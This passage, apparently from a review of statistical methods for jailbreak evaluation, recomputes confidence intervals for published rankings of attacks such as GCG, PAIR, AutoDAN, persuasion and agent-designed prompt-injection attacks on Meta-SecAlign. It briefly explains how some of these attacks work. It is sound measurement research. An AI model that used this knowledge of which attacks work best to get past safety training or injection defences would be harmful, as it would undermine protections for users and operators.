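Part of the contrast comes from how the audit chose its responses. It included only responses that one judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Successes were also rare among the original responses, and when successes are rare, even a good judge's flags are mostly wrong. If 1% of responses are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, only about one flagged response in five is harmful.

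Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mu's second dataset also excludes them and the best judges were right about 93% to 95% of it. But 78% of the responses in that dataset are failures, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would score 78%. The audit also counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even with instructions that wouldn't work, whereas the people who labelled Mu's second dataset required a complete answer. Each of Mu's datasets comes from a paper that also introduced one of the six judges, so the dataset may favour that judge.

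A judge's accuracy in one study therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in another. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. That is enough to catch a judge that fails badly, but not to rank two attacks whose success rates differ by a few percentage points.

Correcting for judge errors can change which attack ranks first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one case, Best-of-N, which samples up to 10,000 responses per request, fell from first to last. This correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT's judge had passed as safe.

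Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because averaging their verdicts reduces only the errors they don't share. On several requests in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong.

### Same attack, different code

Implementation details can bias a comparison even with a perfect judge. GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 71% to 85% across five reasonable configurations with a system prompt, each tested on the same 100 requests. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. If all five configurations had a true rate of 77% and independent results, the highest and lowest would still differ by about 10 points on average, so chance may account for much of the 14-point range. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop to 47%, which is more than four standard errors below the reference configuration's 77%.

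The effect of the whitespace error on Llama 2 is equally hard to attribute to chance. After 250 steps, the attack's success rate was 91% with the correct code and 63% with the faulty code. Llama 2 starts every response with a space token. GCG searches for text that makes a chosen reply more likely, but the faulty code left this token out of the reply, so the search had to push the model towards an opening it would never normally produce. The faulty code produces no error message, and the missing token is invisible in the printed text.

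Other faults make an attack look too strong. GCG works with tokens, and some token sequences can't result from any text a user could type. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations often fail to exclude such sequences, so some of the attacks counted as successes would be impossible in a real chat.

The choice of target reply can also favour one attack over another. Nearly all the target replies supplied with HarmBench open with the same phrase of agreement. A model that normally agrees with different wording is harder to push towards that phrase, so GCG may do badly against it. PAIR relies much less on the target reply. A researcher who ran both attacks on 5,000 requests with the supplied replies would measure GCG's disadvantage precisely, but might mistake it for a weakness of the algorithm.

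### When do two success rates measure the same thing?

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by three choices: what counts as success, which distribution of requests the attacker draws from, and under what conditions the attack runs. The conditions include the attacker's access and resources. A further rule determines how the results of several tries combine into one result per request. They then give two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison:

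1. Conceptual coherence: the two underlying quantities can sensibly be compared, and comparing them would support the claim.
2. Measurement validity: each success rate really measures its quantity, without serious bias from the judge or the choice of requests.

Their main example of a failure of the first condition is the comparison mentioned earlier, between the best of 392 tries and a single try. GCG made the single try, after 500 steps, and its reported success rate was 31%. Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the target model's sampling settings, made the 392 tries by getting eight responses at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the best response, and the reported success rate was 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also test 392 of the prompts that GCG produced along the way.

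A rerun of the experiment collected repeated responses at every setting. On the same model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at almost all settings. The large increase came from taking the best of many varied responses. In another test, 160 unmodified requests, each sent to a smaller model 50 times, had a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier benchmark had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge.

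Papers can use the same label for different quantities. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several prompt templates works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If two templates each work on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

Studies also define success differently. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven attack studies. Some count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require a harmful response or one that violates a particular company's policy. We can't tell from the rates alone whether an attack that scores 60% under the first definition is stronger than one that scores 50% under the last.

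The second condition is stricter than a ranking requires. If the judge's error rates are the same for both attacks and each attack gets one try, the measured order is right on average even though both measured success rates are wrong. But using the same judge for both attacks doesn't guarantee equal error rates. For instance, attacks that append meaningless text may produce more confused replies, which some judges mistake for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each attack and target model.

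### From one kind of request to another

A large test set of one kind of request gives a precise result for that kind only. Suppose attack A leads attack B by 20 points on requests about computer crime, with negligible sampling error. Let $w$ be the share of other kinds among all the requests that matter. In the worst case, B always succeeds on those and A never does, so A's overall lead is at least

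$$0.2(1-w)-w$$

This is positive only if $w$ is below one sixth. If other kinds make up half of all requests, A's overall lead could be anywhere from −40 to 60 points. Such extremes are unlikely, since an attack that works on one kind of request will often work on others, but that assumption can't be tested with data on computer crime. Twenty requests of another kind would give more direct evidence. If A succeeded on 12 of them, Wilson's interval for its success rate on that kind would be 39% to 78%.

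Beyer and colleagues describe the requests in public datasets as mostly short, repetitive, in English and limited to a single turn of conversation. They suspect this narrowness helps explain why simple changes, such as translating a request, work so well. A ranking on these datasets is weak evidence about long conversations or other languages, and judges trained mainly on English may also make more mistakes in those languages.

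Some test requests don't belong to the category they are meant to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a benchmark had labelled as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the rules, complying with seven might, and complying with two would not. Success rates on such requests are weak evidence of how well an attack works on forbidden ones.

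Splitting the results by kind of harm lets readers weight each kind by how often they expect it. The split doesn't show which kind a model resists best, since the requests in one category may be easier to refuse than those in another. Chouldechova and colleagues accept comparisons between categories if the requests in each follow the distribution that real users send. The model with the higher rate in a category then complies more often in actual use, whatever the reason.

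## What do published rankings support once intervals are added?

Adding intervals to three published comparisons shows which of their claims are supported. Unless credited to a paper, the intervals, rank ranges and p-values here are new calculations from published figures. They cover only sampling error, and most treat the attacks' results as independent, although the attacks usually ran on the same cases. If researchers released the outcome of each attack on each case, paired tests would give more precise answers.

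### Eight attacks on Vicuna

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Vicuna-7B with 50 requests. These are the results under their language-model judge:

| Attack | Responses per request | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval (calculated) | Possible ranks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 5 | 100% | 93% to 100% | 1 |
| Rewriting | up to 25 | 64% | 50% to 76% | 2 to 4 |
| AutoDAN | 1, after a search | 64% | 50% to 76% | 2 to 4 |
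| In-context examples | 1 | 44% | 31% to 58% | 2 to 7 |
| PAIR | up to 9 | 34% | 22% to 48% | 4 to 7 |
| GCG | 1, after a search | 34% | 22% to 48% | 4 to 7 |
| DeepInception | 1 | 32% | 21% to 46% | 4 to 7 |
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 6% | 2% to 16% | 8 |
| Unmodified request | 1 | 24% | 14% to 37% | |

The possible ranks come from unpaired tests of all 28 pairs of attacks, with Holm's correction. Nineteen of the differences are significant. They support the first and last places well, but the order in between is mostly uncertain. The in-context attack, which shows the model examples of compliance, could rank anywhere from second to seventh.

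Persuasion succeeded on every request, so the published rates are enough for a paired test. The two attacks' outcomes differ only on the 18 requests where rewriting failed, and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.000008.

Rewriting and AutoDAN each lead the in-context attack by 20 points. Their intervals overlap with its interval, but the difference can still be significant. The unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.045, which would be significant if this were the only comparison, but isn't after correcting for all 28 comparisons.

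Rewriting succeeded on ten more requests than the in-context attack. A paired test could find this difference significant or not, depending on how often the in-context attack succeeded where rewriting failed. If it never did, the requests on which only one attack succeeded would split 10 to 0, and the exact p-value would be 0.002. If it succeeded on all 18 requests that rewriting failed on, the split would be 28 to 18 and the p-value about 0.18. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the in-context attack succeeded on at most five of those 18.

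GCG succeeds on 34% of requests, compared with 24% when the requests are unmodified. That is a lead of five requests, and the unpaired p-value is 0.27. McNemar's exact test can't give a significant result for a lead of fewer than six requests, whatever the individual outcomes were. The mid-p version could give one here, but only if GCG also succeeded on all 12 requests that worked unmodified.

That minimum allows a quick check without software. A lead below 12 percentage points cannot be significant by the exact test with 50 cases, nor can a lead below six points with 100. A larger lead is not necessarily significant.

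Only persuasion, AutoDAN and rewriting clearly did better than the unmodified requests in unpaired tests of each attack, again with Holm's correction. The low-resource-language attack did worse than the unmodified requests, but its p-value of 0.01 just misses the corrected threshold.

However, unmodified requests had only one try, while persuasion had five and rewriting had up to 25. If every request had a 24% chance of success per try, five unmodified tries would succeed on $1-0.76^5$, or 75%, of requests. Differences in difficulty between requests can only lower this figure, so it is close to an upper limit at this success rate. Persuasion's success rate would still be clearly above 75%, but rewriting's might not be. AutoDAN's lead doesn't have this problem because AutoDAN also produced a single final response, though it used far more computation to do so.

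Persuasion's first place also depends on the judge and the target model. On Vicuna, under the trained classifier, persuasion scores 18% and the low-resource-language attack scores 80%. On the other two models, under the same language-model judge as in the table, DeepInception leads persuasion by 30% to 22% and by 50% to 36%. Neither lead is significant (p = 0.36 and p = 0.16), but persuasion is not the clear winner on either model.

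None of this contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' own caveats, but it is a reason not to quote the column as a league table.

### A new attack between two versions of an old one

*Claudini* compares attacks by their loss on random target strings, using $10^{17}$ FLOPs per string for every attack. The best older attack has an average loss of 4.02 (standard deviation 1.0) at its default settings and 2.45 (standard deviation 1.2) after 100 tuning trials. An attack written by an agent running on the language model GLM-5.1 has a loss of 3.64 (standard deviation 1.9).

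The new attack therefore beats the older attack with default settings, but tuning the older attack improves it by far more than switching to the new one. The target model assigns each token of the target string a probability of about 1.8% (geometric mean) under the older attack with default settings, 2.6% under the new attack, and 8.6% under the tuned older attack.

The statistical significance of the differences depends on the number of targets, which *Claudini* does not state for the held-out test. The agents developed their attacks on five targets, so the table below shows the intervals if the test also used five. It also shows how many targets would be needed for differences of this size to be significant. The calculations use Welch's t-test, which allows the two attacks to have different spreads, and assume that the standard deviations describe variation between targets.

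| Comparison | Difference in loss | 95% interval with five targets | Targets needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack minus older attack at defaults | −0.38 | −2.7 to 2.0 | about 125 |
| New attack minus tuned older attack | 1.19 | −1.2 to 3.6 | about 16 |
| Tuned older attack minus its defaults | −1.57 | −3.2 to 0.1 | about 6 |

With five targets, none of the three differences is significant. With 20, the tuned attack's lead over the new attack would be significant, but the new attack's lead over the untuned one still wouldn't be. The attacks ran on the same targets, so their results can be paired, which would reduce the number of targets needed. If their losses had a correlation of 0.5, the comparison between the new and untuned attacks would need about 75 targets instead of 125.

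I-GCG, another older attack, reaches 2.24 after tuning, which is lower than the tuned figure of 2.45. This gap is small compared with the spreads, so the order of the two attacks is unclear.

Some of the other new attacks do much better. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the attack claude_v82 has a mean loss of 0.27 (standard deviation 0.4), compared with 2.24 (standard deviation 1.3) for tuned I-GCG. Even with five targets, that difference would have a p-value of about 0.025. On Llama-2-7B, however, claude_v82 has a loss of 4.49, while an older attack reaches 3.41 at its default settings. The best of the agents' attacks therefore beat tuned older ones on some models, but an average over models doesn't show where they do worse.

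Tuned settings don't always carry over between models either. ADC, an older attack that works on continuous approximations of text, has a lower loss with tuned settings than with the defaults on Qwen-2.5-7B (5.24 vs. 8.62), but a higher loss on Llama-2-7B (10.89 vs. 6.63). Averaged over five models, the tuned settings are worse, with a loss of 6.03 vs. 4.47 for the defaults. A baseline labelled "tuned" may therefore be weaker than the untuned version on a model it wasn't tuned for.

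The agents and the program that tuned the older attacks could each run 100 experiments, but *Claudini* set no limit on the agents' own computation, and one run with GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens. The agents could also read the code of more than 30 earlier attacks, while the tuning program could only change the settings of one attack. This setup is reasonable for showing that agents can find strong attacks, but it is less useful for deciding whether a new attack's lead comes from a better algorithm or better settings. The paper also reports that the agents mainly recombined existing ideas.

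An older attack that ranks low on random targets may still be good at jailbreaks. Nine of the 33 older attacks had parts designed for safety tasks, such as rewards from a judge, and *Claudini* removed most of these parts to compare the attacks purely as optimisers. It warns that some attacks may have ranked low because they depend on the removed parts.

### From 56% to 82%

The second experiment in *Claudini* tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model reads for its user. The targets are two versions of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore such instructions. An attack succeeds if the model outputs one particular word, so judge errors hardly matter.

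On 50 cases with the larger, 70-billion-parameter version, the best new attack succeeded on 100% (Wilson interval 93% to 100%) and the best older one on 82% (69% to 90%). As with persuasion, the perfect score makes a paired test possible, provided both attacks ran on the same cases. If they did, their results differed on 9 cases, all in favor of the new attack. That gives an exact p-value of 0.004 and an interval of 7 to 29 percentage points for the new attack's lead.

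The result is also fairly robust to selection bias. One of the attacks that reached 100%, claude_v63, came from a run of about 100 versions, and the paper included it in the test on random targets partly because it had done so well on this model. If all 100 versions had a true success rate of 82% and ran on the 50 cases, the probability that a given version succeeded on every case would be $0.82^{50}$, or about 1 in 20,000, and the chance that at least one did so would be below 0.5%. If the older attack's true rate were 90%, near the top of its interval, and the new versions were no better, this chance could be as high as 40%. Rerunning the chosen attack on new cases would remove the doubt.

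On the smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, two new attacks succeeded on 92% (interval 81% to 97%) and 84% (71% to 92%) of the cases. This compares two agents, one running on Kimi and one on Claude Opus, rather than new attacks with old ones. The unpaired p-value is 0.22. The four-case lead could not be significant in a paired test either. Even if the attacks differed on only those four cases, the exact p-value would be 0.125 and the mid-p value 0.06.

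*Claudini*'s figure for the best older attack on the larger model changed between versions. The March 2026 abstract gives 56% for the best baseline, while the later abstract gives 82% for the best earlier automated methods. The ICML website has an entry with each abstract, so a reader may find either number.

The change is from 28 successful cases to 41. If both figures come from the same 50 cases, the exact paired p-value is at most 0.03, whatever the individual outcomes were, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The later paper doesn't explain the change. The researchers may have added a stronger older attack, tuned an existing one, given it more computation or changed the evaluation. If tuning was the cause, the first figure shows how default settings can bias a comparison towards new attacks. If they added an attack, the first comparison had left out the strongest competitor.

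The new attack's score stayed at 100%, but its lead over the best baseline fell from 44 points to 18. The paired interval for the lead is 30 to 58 points with the March figures and 7 to 29 with the later ones, so the two intervals don't overlap. Both calculations are correct for the figures they use. The intervals describe the uncertainty from the choice of cases, but they don't account for the possibility that next month's best baseline will be much stronger.

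The 100% figure also comes from attacks that worked on tokens directly, and the paper notes that some of the resulting text might not turn back into the same tokens if someone typed it in. The larger model ran at reduced numerical precision. The ten published examples all use the same hidden instruction in different documents, so it is much more reasonable to apply the interval to other documents than to other instructions.

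The agents' attacks also did better than the older ones in the paper's third experiment, which used 40 queries to a safety classifier. However, the table reports the variant from each run that had the highest success rate on the test, so selection bias probably exaggerates the agents' lead.

### A claim that needed two significant results

Beyer and colleagues re-analysed a comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. It compares models rather than attacks, but the arithmetic is the same. The table adds intervals to the public results. Beyer and colleagues calculated the p-values, assuming independent results.

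| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | about 232 of 250: 89% to 95% | about 222 of 250: 84% to 92% | 0.12 |
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT), human labels | about 288 of 313: 88% to 94% | about 282 of 313: 86% to 93% | 0.38 |

o1's lead is not significant at the 5% level on either the harmless or the harmful requests. The interval for the lead is −1 to 9 points on the harmless requests and −2 to 6 on the harmful ones.

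The original claim was that o1 did better on both kinds of request, so both tests have to be significant to support it. If the true rates equal the measured ones, a test on the 313 harmful requests has about a 14% chance of detecting the difference, compared with the 34% given earlier for the harmless requests. If the two results are independent, both would be significant in about 5% of experiments. Tests on these public datasets were therefore very unlikely to establish the claim even if it was true, so the lack of significance is weak evidence against it.

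Per-request outcomes could change the verdict on the harmless requests without any new requests. The lead is ten cases, as with rewriting and the in-context attack, so the exact paired test is significant if Claude succeeded where o1 failed on at most five requests. Since o1 failed on about 18, Claude would also have to have failed on at least 13 of those. This is quite possible, because requests that only sound dangerous may well mislead both models.

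The human-labelled comparison has less room for this. o1's lead is about six requests, so it would be significant only if o1 never failed where Claude succeeded. A 7–1 split already gives 0.07. (The counts come from percentages that the paper rounded, so the lead could be one or two requests larger or smaller.)

### Which claims survive?

The sample sizes in this table give an unpaired test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true rates equal the measured ones.

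| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion beats the other seven attacks on Vicuna, under the language-model judge | Survives | At least 18 wins to 0 against each |
| An agent-designed attack beats the older attacks tested on the larger Meta-SecAlign | Survives | 9 wins to 0 |
| Rewriting and AutoDAN beat the in-context attack | More cases could settle it | About 95 requests per attack |
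| One agent's attack beats another's on the smaller Meta-SecAlign (92% against 84%) | More cases could settle it | About 255 cases per attack |
| GCG beats unmodified requests | More cases could settle it | About 320 requests each |
| o1 answers more harmless requests than Claude | More cases could settle it | About 800 requests per model |
| o1 refuses more harmful requests than Claude | More cases could settle it | About 3,200 requests per model |
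| Rewriting beats DeepInception | Needs matched settings | The order reversed when the numbers of responses and searches changed |
| The GLM-5.1 agent's attack beats the best older attack | Needs matched settings | True at the older attack's defaults, false after tuning |
| The lead on the larger Meta-SecAlign is 44 points, or 18 | Needs matched settings | The baseline rose by 26 points without explanation |

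The intervals support the first two claims only in a narrow form. Persuasion's lead holds for new requests of the same kind on the same model, with the same judge and budgets. The lead on Meta-SecAlign holds over the older attacks tested by the time of the later version, at the settings used in those tests. The size of that lead is much less certain than its direction.

Some claims belong in more than one group. Testing GCG and unmodified requests on 320 cases would probably show whether one response after a GCG search succeeds more often than one response to the unmodified request, but it would not show whether the search is worth its computation. By the FLOP counts given earlier, 250 steps of GCG use about as much compute as 22,000 responses to the unmodified request, which could easily succeed more often with that many tries. The comparison between rewriting and the in-context attack has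 a similar problem, since rewriting could draw up to 25 responses and the in-context attack only one.

For claims like these, it makes sense to match the settings before collecting more requests. New settings change the gap between the attacks, which determines how many requests the comparison needs. If the true rates were 64% and 54% after matching, instead of 64% and 44%, an unpaired test would need about 375 requests per attack instead of 95. Extra requests collected before matching would only give a more precise answer about the old settings.
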